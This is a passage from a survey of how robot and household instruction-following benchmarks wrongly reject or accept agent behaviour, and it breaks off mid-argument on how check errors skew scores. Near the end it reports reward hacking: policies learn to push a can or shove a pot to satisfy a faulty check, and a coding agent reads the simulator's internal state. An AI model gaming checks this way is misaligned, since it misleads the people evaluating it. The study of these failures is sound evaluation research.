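A program fills in templates to produce instructions such as "pull the top drawer 50% open", and sometimes replaces the percentage with "half" or "two quarters". The accepted ranges for different amounts don't overlap, so a drawer that is 30% open satisfies an instruction to open it 25% but not one to open it 50%.

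The timing of the check matters more in ARNOLD than in CALVIN. A robot that pulls a drawer all the way open moves it through the halfway point, so it would pass "50% open" if the check needed only a single moment of success. ARNOLD waits until the robot has finished its last movement and then requires the amount to stay within the range for two seconds. In the pouring task, the program measures the remaining water once the cup is upright again, according to *Tasks* in ARNOLD's documentation.

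Gong and colleagues held back one of the four amounts in each task to see whether a policy could apply what it had learned to a new one. PerAct, the best type of policy they tested, succeeded in 42% of ordinary test episodes but only 4% of those with a new amount. When the task was to lift a bottle, it succeeded in 94% of episodes with a height it had practiced but only 2% with a new height. A policy that lifts the bottle to the nearest familiar height will fail, because that height is at least 10 centimeters off and the tolerance is 5 centimeters. The results suggest that PerAct had learned each amount as a separate command rather than as a point on a scale.

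These instructions all give an exact amount, so the designers only had to choose a tolerance, which they based on human behavior. A word like "slightly" would be harder to test, because people may disagree about how far open a slightly open drawer is.

### How much grammar a benchmark requires

A benchmark's sentences can have a rich structure that an agent doesn't need to use. The clearest evidence comes from gSCAN, a grid-world benchmark with commands such as "walk to the red square cautiously". gSCAN compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence, so unlike BabyAI, it can test manner.

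*ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) found that word order in gSCAN's commands carries no information. Each command has a verb, one description of an object and sometimes an adverb, so a reader could scramble the words and still recover its only possible meaning. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) gives "walk to a red big square" as a typical command, which is as clear as "walk to a big red square".

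Even the individual words are often unnecessary. One of gSCAN's tests examines whether an agent that has learned "yellow" and "square" separately can understand "yellow square". Wu and colleagues counted how often the agent needed both words to find the right object:

| What the agent needs | Share of test examples |
|---|---|
| Both the color and the shape | 62.7% |
| Only the color | 25.2% |
| Only the shape | 10.6% |
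| Either one | 1.4% |

In more than a third of the examples, an agent that understood only one of the words could still find the target. A similar test with red squares required both words in 62.5% of examples. One word was enough when it described none of the other objects chosen for the grid, for example when nothing else was yellow.

ReaSCAN, a new benchmark built to fix this, has commands that can describe an object by its relation to others, such as an object "that is in the same row as a small red circle". The program that fills the grid adds objects that would be the target if the agent misread the command. Some of them match the command with two descriptions swapped, so the agent has to know which adjective belongs to which noun.

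An older neural network got 94% of the simple commands right, but only 53% of those with two relative clauses. When Wu and colleagues kept the same kind of sentence but chose the other objects in the grid at random, its score rose to 90%. The network therefore did badly only when the grid contained objects that fit a misreading of the command, and not because of sentence length alone. A stronger network scored 97% on commands with two relative clauses, but only 22% when one clause was nested inside another, a structure it had not seen in training.

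Some BabyAI instructions require more grammar than gSCAN does. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" and "put the blue box next to the red ball" contain the same words, but the agent has to move a different object in each. Order also matters when "then" joins two instructions. Word order doesn't matter in "go to the red ball", and if the room has only one ball, the agent doesn't need the word "red" either.

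*One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026), a benchmark for instructions involving prohibition, exclusion, number and order, has a similar weakness. Four language models chose from lists of objects or actions recorded with a real robot, without moving the robot. All four were better at keeping their answer when only the wording changed than at changing it when the task changed. Three also failed some combined instructions after passing every part separately.

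Liu and colleagues give this example of an instruction that combines three requirements: "Choose exactly 1 object: object_4; exclude object_2 and never inspect object_3." A model could find the answer, object 4, without understanding "exactly", "exclude" or "never". In another example, the model has to inspect all the listed objects except object 2, and must not inspect object 3. A model that missed either restriction there would choose the wrong set.

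## When do the checks reject a reasonable reading?

An agent can pass some of these checks while ignoring most of the instruction, and it can also fail after doing what the instruction asks. Some of these false rejections can be predicted from the published rules. Researchers found others while sorting through failed episodes or reusing a benchmark's instructions. Most of that work concerns ALFRED.

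### One word, several kinds of object

ALFRED's check tests for particular kinds of object and furniture, but workers wrote the instructions in their own words. In one demonstration, the robot moves a watch to a coffee table. Shridhar and colleagues print three workers' goal sentences for it. Two mention a coffee table, but the third is "Put a watch on a table." The watch started out near the television, on a piece of furniture that the workers called a table, a cabinet and a TV stand. An agent given only the third sentence could reasonably put the watch on a side table, but the check would return failure.

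Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *LoTa-Bench*, tested language models as planners of household tasks. To show the models what a plan looks like, they drew goal sentences at random from ALFRED's training data and set each beside its solution. Their longest list has 18 pairs. In five of them, the sentence and the solution name different things:

| What the worker wrote | What the solution uses |
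|---|---|
| "Put a spoon in the sink." | A ladle |
| "Put a pan with a spoon in it on the table." | A pot |
| "Place a cold potato on the table." | A counter top |
| "Put the chilled sliced cabbage in the trash bin." | A lettuce |
| "Moving a bowl to the shelf." | A cup, which the robot also heats |

A mismatch causes a false rejection only if the room contains an object that fits the worker's word. If the worker writes "cabbage" for a lettuce and the kitchen has no cabbage, the agent will probably choose the lettuce. But if the worker writes "spoon" for a ladle and the kitchen has both, an agent that puts the spoon in the sink has done what the worker asked and still fails. Five out of 18 comes from a small sample, so the share across ALFRED could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to just over half.

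### Another way to get the same result

One worker summarized a demonstration as "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter." A slice fried in a pan fits this instruction, but ALFRED counts a slice as cooked only if it was heated in a microwave.

Whether this rejection is unfair depends on the worker's wording. Another ALFRED sentence asks for "a microwaved potato", which rules out the stove, but "cooked", "hot" and "heated" don't. The instructions for each stage usually make the intended appliance clear, but many agents never receive them. Choi and colleagues gave the planners they tested only the goal sentence. In *OPEx*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) did the same with an agent they built from several language models.

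Restricting a planner's actions can hide cases where the check would reject a reasonable reading. Choi and colleagues let their planners choose only from 214 steps that occur in ALFRED's training solutions, so a planner couldn't try a step that none of those solutions used.

### What the sentence leaves out

In another of ALFRED's demonstrations, the robot takes a cloth from a rack, rinses it in the sink and puts it back on the rack. Two workers mentioned both the washing and the rack or shelf, but the third wrote "Clean a red cloth." An agent that rinses the cloth and leaves it in the sink has followed this instruction, but it fails the check, which also requires the cloth to be back on the rack.

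A sentence can also mention a requirement without making it sound like one. In another example from Shridhar and colleagues, a worker asked for sliced lettuce, chilled in the fridge "so you can put it on the counter top". The quoted words could be an instruction or the reason for the cooling. An agent that takes them as the reason will leave the lettuce in the fridge and fail.

The instruction "Moving a bowl to the shelf" is worse, because it names a bowl instead of a cup and omits the heating. An agent that moves a bowl to the shelf fails, and so does one that guesses the worker meant the cup but doesn't heat it.

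### A starting state that rules out success

In CALVIN, an instruction can arrive in a state that makes success impossible. Under the CALVIN paper's conditions for lifting, the robot can't succeed at lifting a block if its gripper is still touching the block after a push when the instruction arrives.

The released code drops that condition but has a similar one for pushing a block into the drawer. If the gripper is touching a block when the robot receives that instruction, the robot has to push a different block into the drawer to pass.

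The distance thresholds can also reject a reasonable reading. Suppose the robot has opened the drawer 11 centimeters, and its arm then knocks the drawer 2 centimeters inward during another task. When the next instruction is to close the drawer, the robot shuts it completely but fails the check, because the drawer has moved only 9 centimeters and the check requires 10.

BabyAI's early verifier has a similar problem when an agent that must go to a ball and then pick up a key reaches the ball already holding the only key.

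### Left at the start or left on arrival

At the start of each episode, BabyAI fixes which objects count as "on your left". This is a natural reading of a single clause, but when people give directions, they often mean the listener's left at a later point in the route. For example, "Walk to the church, then take the street on your left" refers to the walker's left at the church.

Suppose an agent starts in column 2, row 5, facing right, and has to "go to the red ball, then pick up the key on your left". The ball is in column 6, row 8. The agent walks along row 5 to column 6, turns right so that it faces down the grid, and moves to row 7, where the ball is directly in front of it. The room has two keys:

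| Key | Position (column, row) | Seen from the start | Seen from the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (3, 2) | left | right |
| Green | (8, 7) | right | left |

Someone guiding the agent step by step would mean the green key, while someone describing the room at the start would mean the blue one. BabyAI's rule accepts only the blue key. An agent that picks up the green key can still put it down and fetch the blue one before time runs out, but it has no reason to if it treats the task as finished.

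### Counting faulty instructions in ALFRED

All the verdicts above follow from the rules. To find out how often something similar happens in practice, someone has to examine real failures. Choi and colleagues did this for GPT-3, the most successful planner in their main experiment on ALFRED, and sorted its 162 failures by cause:

| Cause | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Taking a pan instead of a pot | 51 |
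| Wrong action | Picking up a tomato instead of slicing it | 46 |
| Not accounting for what is visible | Reaching for something in a closed drawer | 21 |
| Ambiguous or incorrect instruction | The instruction confuses a glass with a cup | 19 |
| Not accounting for physical limits | Putting an object on a table that is already full | 15 |
| Misunderstood instruction | Using the wrong kind of lamp when the instruction says "lamp" | 10 |

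Faulty instructions account for 19 of the failures, or 11.7%. Since GPT-3 succeeded in 21.36% of episodes, there were about 206 episodes in all, and roughly 9% of them failed because of faulty instructions.

This is only a rough guide to the rate of false rejections. In some of the 19 episodes, the planner may have done something that fits no reading of the instruction. But Choi and colleagues classify the lamp example as the planner's misunderstanding, although both a desk lamp and a floor lamp fit the word "lamp". Adding all ten failures in that category would raise the figure to 14% of episodes. The largest category may contain more cases, since one of the 18 sentences in the list above has the word "pan" where the solution uses a pot.

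In ALFRED's own test with human players, the checks wrongly rejected at most nine of 100 attempts. But those players had the full directives, while GPT-3 had only the goal sentences.

*EmbodiedBench* adapts ALFRED and reports errors in the original instructions. Some said "potato" when the task required a tomato, so an agent that followed them couldn't succeed. The paper corrects instructions by hand and rewords 50 short tasks to make them less ambiguous, but it doesn't report how many instructions were wrong. The published scores don't compare one agent on the same tasks with the old and new wording, so they don't show how much the errors mattered.

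*EmbodiedBench* also found that a "put down" command in an earlier version of the simulator code could leave an object on top of the sink instead of in it. The agent had chosen the right action, so the failure was unfair to the planner, but it wasn't a false rejection because the object was in the wrong place. *RoboAgent* (2026), a paper on another household planner, attributes about 17% of its planner's failures to such low-level problems, which aren't false rejections either. For example, the agent may see several objects of the same kind and have no way to specify which one it wants.

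Instructions can be wrong even when the writer sees the exact goal. For a second household simulator, Choi and colleagues gave workers the goal conditions and asked for matching instructions. They collected 1,000 instructions but kept only 611, after removing those that misinterpreted the conditions. One of the examples they print is still mismatched, since the goal is to have juice and an apple on the coffee table but the instruction asks for a cupcake and an apple. An agent that obeyed it would meet only one of the two conditions.

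Nobody seems to have published a similar count for BabyAI or CALVIN. A program writes BabyAI's instructions, so they won't call a ladle a spoon, but people can still disagree about what "left" means. For CALVIN, a researcher could replay failed episodes and ask people whether the robot had followed the instruction.

### Letting the agent ask

A person who hears "pick up the knife" and sees two knives can ask which one. *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) adapts ALFRED so that an agent can ask too. In the paper's example, the agent asks what the knife looks like and learns that it is yellow.

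DialFRED's check is also stricter than ALFRED's. *HELPER-X* (2024), which tests one agent on four household benchmarks, points out that DialFRED requires a specific object, whereas ALFRED accepts any object of the right kind. If a room has two knives and an agent that can't ask questions picks up the wrong one, DialFRED rejects a reasonable reading of the instruction. When the agent can ask, the answer tells it which knife is meant, so picking up the other is no longer a reasonable reading.

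To find out what people would ask, Gao and colleagues showed workers an instruction and a ten-second video of the room. The workers chose or wrote a question that might help, watched a second video of the solution, and then answered their own question. This produced 53,000 questions and answers. Two workers saw each task, but they agreed on the question only slightly more often than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

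In unfamiliar rooms, an agent that could ask questions completed 33.6% of tasks, averaging 0.71 questions per task, compared with 18.3% for an agent that couldn't. Most of this improvement probably has little to do with ambiguity. Workers asked where something was in 72% of their questions and what it looked like in only 22%. When Gao and colleagues withheld half of the answers about appearance and let the agent adapt, its success rate fell by just 1.2 percentage points.

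The results also can't show how often ALFRED's own directives are ambiguous, because Gao and colleagues deliberately made instructions vaguer. For example, they shortened "go to the microwave and open the microwave" to "open the microwave". This tests whether an agent can work out from its position that it has to walk to the microwave first, but it doesn't create a second reading of what the speaker wants.

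### When the speaker is vague on purpose

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) argues that DialFRED's questions gather information rather than resolve ambiguity. Its benchmark has 10,000 episodes in which the instruction may be ambiguous and the robot has to infer its meaning from the speaker's earlier actions. The episodes take place in text, in scenes that typically have more than 200 movable objects.

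In one episode, a simulated person takes fruit out of the refrigerator and gets ready to slice it on the countertop. She then asks the robot, "can you hand me that one on the table please?" Her request could refer to anything on the table, but her actions show that she wants the knife.

A program creates each episode in four steps:

1. It chooses a household goal for the person, such as bottling fruit, and plans how she could achieve it.
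2. It carries out part of the plan while the robot watches, and stops at a random point.
3. It chooses something the robot could do to help, which becomes the hidden subgoal.
4. It generates a sentence for that subgoal, using a model of a speaker who wants to be understood but also wants to keep the sentence short.

The check tests the subgoal and ignores the sentence. If the person wants a large ceramic object, the subgoal is:

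∃*x* (holding(person, *x*) ∧ large(*x*) ∧ ceramic(*x*))

The symbol ∃*x* means "there is some object *x* such that", so the check passes if the person is holding any object that is both large and ceramic. If she says only "bring me a large one" and the robot brings a large wooden bowl, the check returns failure because the bowl isn't ceramic.

Whether this is a false rejection depends on what the robot saw the person do earlier, since those actions are part of the instruction's setting. The check was right if they made it clear that only a ceramic object would do, but it rejected a reasonable reading if the wooden bowl would have served just as well. ALFRED's agents have no such clues. An agent that reads "Put a watch on a table" can't observe the worker to find out which table the worker meant.

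Every agent trained on HandMeThat succeeded in under 20% of test episodes. That figure doesn't distinguish failures where the agent ignored the clues from failures where the clues fitted several objects and the agent chose the wrong one.

### Can a benchmark simply choose one reading?

A designer could reply that any test needs some convention. If "heat" always means using the microwave, and the training data shows this, an agent can learn the rule and the test is fair.

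Agents can learn arbitrary conventions if they see enough examples. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training agents to follow instructions, used numbers as instructions in a small grid world. A random table, hidden from the agent, matched each number to one of ten squares. The agent learned from 1,024 recorded episodes. With fewer than 16 different numbers, it usually reached the right square. With more, its success rate fell steeply, and a network with twice as many parameters had the same problem. There were an average of 64 episodes per number with 16 numbers, but only two with 512.

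ALFRED's rule for heating meets this condition. Gao and colleagues observe that each kind of step in ALFRED, such as cooling an object, has an almost fixed sequence of actions. BabyAI's rule for "on your left" is just as regular, so the defense works for both rules, at least for agents that train on the benchmark.

It doesn't work for wrong or missing words. One worker writes "table" for a counter top, but many others write "table" for a table, so there is no rule to learn. The agent can only guess what is most likely. Nor does the defense help when CALVIN's first state makes success impossible, because even a robot that knows the condition can't satisfy it.

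Choi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA on 17,468 ALFRED instructions and their solutions. Its success rate on ALFRED rose from 13.66% to 60.08%, but the share of goal conditions it met in the second household simulator fell from 32.22% to 10.38%. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to ALFRED, though we can't tell from this experiment how much of that was the meanings of words, the format of the plans or the rules of the simulator.

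### Agents that never trained on the benchmark

Researchers now often test general-purpose language models on ALFRED's tasks without training them on ALFRED, so the models can learn its conventions only from the prompt. A few examples may not be enough. When Choi and colleagues gave a smaller LLaMA model different random sets of 12 examples, its success rate varied from 9.62% to 17.79%.

Telling an agent the environment's rules helps it complete tasks. Shi and colleagues tested their agent on ALFWorld, the text version of ALFRED. It completed 73% of the games with no special knowledge of the environment, 78% with rules that a language model had worked out by exploring, and 84% with rules written by people. The agent had to learn, for example, that it can hold only one object at a time. Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Socratic Planner*, suspect that this limit explains why their untrained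 planner did badly on tasks with two objects. It planned 79% of cleaning tasks correctly, but only 16% of tasks that involve placing two objects and 11% of those that involve stacking.

These rules describe what the agent can do, and a prompt can cover them in a few lines. The words ALFRED's workers chose are harder to cover because no list of rules could include every unusual name for an object. Shin and colleagues' planner replaces the instruction's name for an object with the simulator's closest match in meaning, so "large metal pan" becomes "pan".

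Language models are good at matching synonyms to the objects and places they refer to. In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (2023), a model given no examples failed only 2 of 100 ALFRED-style tasks that used a synonym for an object or place. Its success rate was 90% under stricter scoring.

An agent that picks the object whose name is closest to the word in the instruction can handle "cabbage", since lettuce is probably the closest match in the kitchen. But when told "Put a spoon in the sink", the same agent will pick up a spoon if there is one, and ALFRED will mark it wrong because the task requires the ladle.

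## When do the checks accept behavior the speaker would not?

A check can wrongly accept an attempt because of something it doesn't test, such as the path an object took or how long the result lasted. Some of the cases below follow from the rules of BabyAI, ALFRED and CALVIN. Others come from recorded attempts by trained robots, mostly in newer benchmarks that also test simulator state.

A surprising success isn't always an error. Each case depends on what the speaker could have meant.

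### Carried instead of pushed

One of CALVIN's instructions for pushing is "go slide the blue block to the left". CALVIN checks only how far the block has moved and whether it touches a surface at the start and end, so a robot can pass by carrying the block instead of sliding it.

A speaker who says "slide" only because it is the obvious way to move a block out of the way would accept carrying the block instead, but not if a coin were balanced on top of it. CALVIN's desk has nothing like the coin, so carrying the block seems a permissible, if loose, reading of the instruction.

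CALVIN's check for "push the block into the drawer" accepts behavior the speaker probably would not. A robot can pass by holding the block over the open drawer and letting go, even though CALVIN has a separate task for placing a block in the drawer. A speaker who uses both "push" and "place" presumably means different things by them.

The instructions for unstacking include both "collapse the stacked blocks" and "go to the tower of blocks and take off the top one". The same test applies to both, so a robot told to take off the top block can succeed by knocking the tower over, even though it is hard to read "take off" as allowing that.

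*Faster and Better?* recorded a similar case in RoboTwin, where the instruction was to pick up a bottle and drop it into a garbage bin. The robot knocked the bottle off the table without ever gripping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that the check counts as the bin. A speaker who cares only about where the bottle ends up might not mind, but the instruction included picking it up.

The audit compared a robot policy with three faster versions of it, which save time by approximating some of its calculations. Under the original check, the full policy succeeded in 24% of attempts and the faster versions in 26% to 28%. The researchers then also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls. The full policy stayed at 24%, and all three faster versions dropped to 22%.

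The effect was larger in a task from VLABench, another robot benchmark, where the robot takes a drink out of a fridge. The check required only that the drink leave the fridge, so the robot passed even if it dropped the carton on the way out. When the researchers required a controlled removal, the success rate of one of the faster versions fell from 19% to 9%, while the full policy's rate fell from 35% to 31%.

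Demonstrations can even train a policy to pass the check without following the instruction. In RoboTwin, some instructions are to pick up pieces of bread with both arms, but the demonstrations use one arm and the check tests only where the bread ends up. In VLABench, one instruction is to grasp a painting, but the demonstration presses a button and passes.

### Sixty degrees for ninety

CALVIN's sentences for one rotation task include "rotate the red block 90 degrees to the right" and "turn the red block right". The check passes both once the block has turned more than 60°. A turn of 61° satisfies the second sentence, but not the first if "90 degrees" is meant even approximately. It is 29° short, which is outside even the 20° tolerance that ARNOLD allows for turning a bottle.

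An incomplete rotation may not reflect a flaw in the policy, because CALVIN checks for success after every action. A robot partway through a 90° rotation passes at 61° and immediately receives its next instruction. A robot that would have stopped at 61° also passes, so the score can't show whether the policy responds correctly to "90 degrees".

Song and colleagues found looser tests in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Many of its checks share routines that test only contact and horizontal distance. A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup, and fruit beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander. A mug upside down under the spout counts as ready for coffee. LIBERO's test for whether one object is inside another also accepted some objects that were not inside, and Li and colleagues note that a later version, LIBERO-X, adds a predicate to remove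 these errors.

The tolerance can also change which policy scores higher. In a RoboTwin task where the robot scans an object, *Faster and Better?* compared the full policy with one of the faster versions. With a tolerance of 25 millimeters, the full policy scored 31% and the faster one 36%. With 50 millimeters, the full policy scored 58% and the faster one 50%.

### True for an instant

BabyAI counts "go to the red ball" as done as soon as the agent is on an adjacent square and facing the ball. An agent that is turning at random or heading somewhere else can therefore pass by accident. If the instruction has only one clause, the episode ends at that point, so even an accidental pass leaves the agent in front of the ball, as the speaker asked.

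Someone who says "go to the door" may want the agent to wait there for a visitor, and would not accept an agent that left at once. BabyAI cannot distinguish an agent that would wait from one that would leave, because the episode ends before either could happen.

Robot benchmarks have the same problem with releasing objects. In RoboTwin, Song and colleagues found ten tasks where the check could report success while the object was still in the gripper. When they let the ten test episodes continue after the verdict, with the gripper still commanded to open, the object ended up in the correct place every time. But a robot that froze at the verdict would get credit for a task it didn't finish, and its recorded episode would look the same as that of a robot that went on to release the object and only got credit a moment early.

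In another RoboTwin task, the robot has to stack three blocks. The check allows each block to overhang the one below by a small amount, but two overhangs in the same direction can together topple the stack. In one test, the stack passed the check and was already falling 60 milliseconds later. The predicate was false again by then, but the episode had ended as a success, even though someone who asked for a stack would not accept a pile of blocks on the table.

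### What the speaker leaves to common sense

ALFRED's goal conditions cover only the objects the task is about. An agent told to put a hot potato slice on the counter can also slice every apple in the kitchen and still pass. An agent can also pass if it leaves the water running after rinsing a mug, or leaves the fridge open after cooling an apple.

A speaker who found the fridge open would probably say that the agent had followed the instruction carelessly, so counting the episode as a success is defensible. Accepting an agent that slices every apple is harder to defend, because the agent can't undo the slicing and the speaker would obviously have objected. Which side effects should count as failure depends on what the speaker values, and neither the instruction nor the simulator state records that.

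ALFRED's path-weighted score penalizes side effects only for the actions they take. If the demonstration has 50 actions and an agent takes 60 because it stopped to slice apples, its score is 50/60, or 0.83. Ten actions spent wandering around the room would lower the score by the same amount. Turning off the faucet also takes an action, so an agent that takes more actions than the demonstration would score slightly higher by leaving the water running.

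A rule that nothing else may move would also reject some correct behavior. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests rewards computed from images of the robot's work, tried giving no reward whenever an object that the instruction didn't name had moved. In a task with several drawers, robots that did the task correctly also nudged the other drawers, so they received no reward.

### The right place by the wrong route

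In Room-to-Room, a navigation benchmark from 2018, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings. It succeeds if it stops within 3 meters of the goal. If the directions are "go through the kitchen, turn left at the stairs and stop by the sofa", an agent that goes through the garden and stops by the sofa still succeeds, although it ignored most of the directions.

Whether this is a false acceptance depends on what the directions are for. A visitor who only needs to find the sofa can take any route, but if someone is asleep in one of the rooms, the speaker may have chosen the route to avoid that room.

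In 2019, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues pointed out in *Stay on the Path* that Room-to-Room could hardly reveal the problem. Its routes were the shortest paths to their goals, so an agent that headed straight for the goal usually followed the directions too. The researchers joined pairs of routes end to end to make a dataset, Room-for-Room, in which the described route is often a detour.

They also proposed a measure of how closely an agent follows the route, called coverage weighted by length score. It has two parts. Coverage is the average, over all points *r* on the described route, of

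exp(−*d*(*r*) / 3)

where *d*(*r*) is the distance in meters from *r* to the nearest point on the agent's path. A point that the agent passes through scores 1, and a point it misses by 3 meters scores 0.37.

The second part penalizes paths of the wrong length, since an agent could cover any route by wandering through the whole building. If *E* is the coverage times the length of the described route, and *L* is the length of the agent's path, the length score is

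*E* / (*E* + |*E* − *L*|)

For example, if an agent covers half of a 20-meter route, *E* is 10 meters. If it walks 10 meters, its length score is 1 and its overall score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it walks 30 meters, its length score falls to 1/3 and its overall score to 0.17.

Jain and colleagues then trained the same kind of agent with two different rewards, one for reaching the goal and one for following the route. In new buildings, the agent rewarded for reaching the goal did so in about 29% of episodes, compared with 26% for the agent rewarded for following the route. A check of the goal alone would therefore rank the first agent higher, even though it followed the route less closely, scoring 0.20 on that measure compared with 0.35 for the second.

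Coverage ignores order, so an agent that walks the route backwards can still cover all of it. Later in 2019, Ilharco, Jain and colleagues proposed normalized dynamic time warping, which takes order into account. It matches points on the agent's path to points on the route in order, adds up the distances between them and converts the total into a score from 0 to 1. When people ranked paths by their similarity to a described route, their rankings agreed more with this measure than with the others the researchers tested.

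Both measures compare the agent's path with a single reference path. If the directions say only "go to the kitchen", an agent that takes another sensible route will score badly without disobeying them. A low score is therefore evidence of a false acceptance only when the directions specify the route.

### How often trained robots pass by mistake

Song and colleagues found 40 faults that cause checks to accept behavior wrongly, and demonstrated them with situations they built themselves. In 17 of the 40, the check lacked a condition that the instruction requires, such as shaking the bottle in a task called "shake bottle". Another 10 checks used an indirect signal, such as the command to open the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. Ten accepted too large a region, and three registered success too early.

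To find out how often trained policies benefit from such faults, Song and colleagues repaired the checks and scored the same attempts with both versions. The repaired checks also require success to last for one second. These are the results for five policies on all 50 RoboTwin tasks:

| Policy | Success rate with the original check | Share of those successes that the repaired check rejected |
|---|---|---|
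| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 3.3% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 3.4% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 5.8% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 6.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 46.2% | 10.2% |

Each policy had between three and five false acceptances per 100 attempts. These make up a larger share of the weaker policies' recorded successes, mainly because those policies had fewer real successes. On RoboCasa365, the share was between 5% and 13% for four policies and zero for two others, but these figures cover only 13 tasks whose checks had known faults. The repairs didn't change the policies' ranking on any of the three benchmarks. The true rates of false acceptance may be higher, since the repaired checks correct only the faults that the audit found.

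More than half of the false acceptances on RoboTwin came from tasks where the robot presses something. The simulator can report contact across a gap of up to 2 centimeters, so a robot that stopped above a bell could pass without touching it. An average over 50 tasks hides differences as large as those on the bell task. With the repaired check, X-VLA's success rate there fell from 95% to 20% and π₀.₅'s fell to zero, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes.

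These rates count only cases where the check misjudged what the robot did. A policy can also do the correct task without reading the instruction as text, as *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) found on LIBERO.

### When the verdict is also the reward

A robot that learns by copying demonstrations usually exploits a faulty check by accident. Reinforcement learning can turn such accidents into habits.

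Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training robot policies, shows how this happens. The policy attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and training compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the others. In one version, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

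Suppose a robot has to lift a can and place it beside a pot. In eight attempts, it tries seven times to lift the can and succeeds once. In the other attempt, it shoves the pot up against the can, and the check passes that too. The rewards are 1 for the two successes and 0 for the six failures:

| Attempts | Reward of each | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One successful lift | 1 | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 | 0.86 |
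| Six failed lifts | 0 | 0 − 2/7 = −0.29 | −1.71 |
| One shove | 1 | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 | 0.86 |

Lifting has a total advantage of −0.86 and shoving has 0.86. If we treat the two methods as single choices, the training step makes shoving more likely and lifting less likely, although the speaker asked for lifting. The check accepts either method, but shoving passed every time the robot tried it and lifting usually failed.

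BabyAI's reward falls with every step the agent takes, so an agent also learns to prefer a shortcut when it passes the check in fewer steps than the intended behavior. Training can reinforce the shortcut only if the agent takes it at least once.

When Wan and colleagues finished their literature search in early July 2026, the only policies they knew of that had learned to exploit a faulty success check were language models working on reasoning problems. A paper published the following month measured this behavior in robot policies.

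### Pushing the can, or the pot

The can and the pot come from a RoboTwin task called Move Can Pot. In every demonstration, the robot gripped the can, moved it and set it down. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) reported that after reinforcement learning with the success check as the only reward, the policy instead pushed the can across the table to the pot. The paper calls this behavior "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut. It also appeared in tasks where the robot has to place one object to the left or right of another.

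*SimpleVLA-RL* describes pushcut as a more efficient solution the policy discovered by itself, and compares it with a language model's sudden insight during training. Whether the check falsely accepts it depends on the instruction's wording. If the instruction is to move the can next to the pot, pushing it there is reasonable. But RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark* gives the task as "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot". A robot that pushes the can hasn't picked it up, though many speakers would be satisfied with the result. RoboTwin varies the wording of its instructions, so the same push may satisfy one instruction but not another.

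After the policy had learned from 1,000 demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised its success rate on this task from 28.1% to 61.2%. The reward is the same for gripping and pushing, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the shortcut.

In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer false acceptance in the same task. The check requires the can to be upright, released and in the right place relative to the pot, but doesn't test which of the two has moved. Some policies learned to leave the can where it was and push the pot toward it, which doesn't fit any reasonable reading of "move the can".

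The behavior probably began as a mistake. When the can is to the left of the pot, the robot should use its left arm, but sometimes it repeated a movement it had learned for cans on the other side. It then reached with its right arm and hit the pot on the way. The simulated pot could slide unrealistically far, sometimes far enough to pass the check.

Deng and colleagues counted a success as a "shove-cheat" if the pot had moved at least 10 centimeters. They trained each method five times from the same initial policy:

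| Training method | Shove-cheat rate across the five runs |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with the verdict as the only reward | 0.7% to 7.0% |
| RL-ZVP, which also uses the policy's own uncertainty | 0.6% to 20.0% |
| Prism-GRPO, which also rewards avoiding other objects | 0.6% to 1.3% |

The first method's rate varied tenfold between runs with the same reward and the same initial policy, so whether a policy learns the shortcut seems to depend partly on chance. Someone who trains only one policy could easily miss the problem.

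Deng and colleagues also ran one policy from each method 25 times on a real robot. The policy trained only on the verdict placed the can properly four times and shoved the pot once. The RL-ZVP policy placed the can properly twice and shoved the pot five times, and the Prism-GRPO policy placed the can properly six times and never shoved the pot. The differences in proper placements are small enough to be due to chance. A real pot also moves much less when the robot hits it, so a shove that passes in simulation often doesn't work on a real table.

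Prism-GRPO's reward is

*R* = success + 0.2 × *q*

where success is 0 or 1, and *q* measures how gently the robot treated everything except the can. It is 1 if the robot touched nothing else and 0 if it hit something hard. A clean placement therefore earns 1.2, a hard shove that passes the check earns 1, and a failure earns at most 0.2. When a group of attempts includes both a clean placement and a shove, the clean placement has the larger advantage. If it includes only a shove and failures, the shove still has the largest advantage, so training can still reinforce it.

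Programs that write robot code can also exploit a success check. Li and colleagues describe FAEA, in which a coding agent repeatedly revises its solution and can run the success check on each attempt. Its developers disqualified two solutions because they read the simulator's internal state or searched through all the possibilities.

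## Does a high score show that the agent understood the words?

A high score can mislead in two ways. The check may reject reasonable interpretations of an instruction or accept behavior the speaker would not. Even if the check makes no errors, the agent may have succeeded without understanding the instructions. A short formula gives the effect of the check's errors on a score. To find out whether success required language, researchers have to remove or change the words and test the agent again.

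### How wrong verdicts change a score

Let *p* be the share of episodes in which the agent really does what the instruction asks, on some reasonable reading. Let *b* be the false rejection rate, the share of those episodes that the check fails. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of the other episodes that the check passes. The check then passes *p*(1 − *b*) of all episodes correctly and (1 − *p*)*a* of them wrongly, so

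measured success = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If *b* = 0.10, a perfect agent (*p* = 1) scores 90%, the same as an agent that fails one episode in ten under a perfect check.

Errors can also put two agents in the wrong order. Suppose each attempts 1,000 episodes, and *b* = 0.10 for both:

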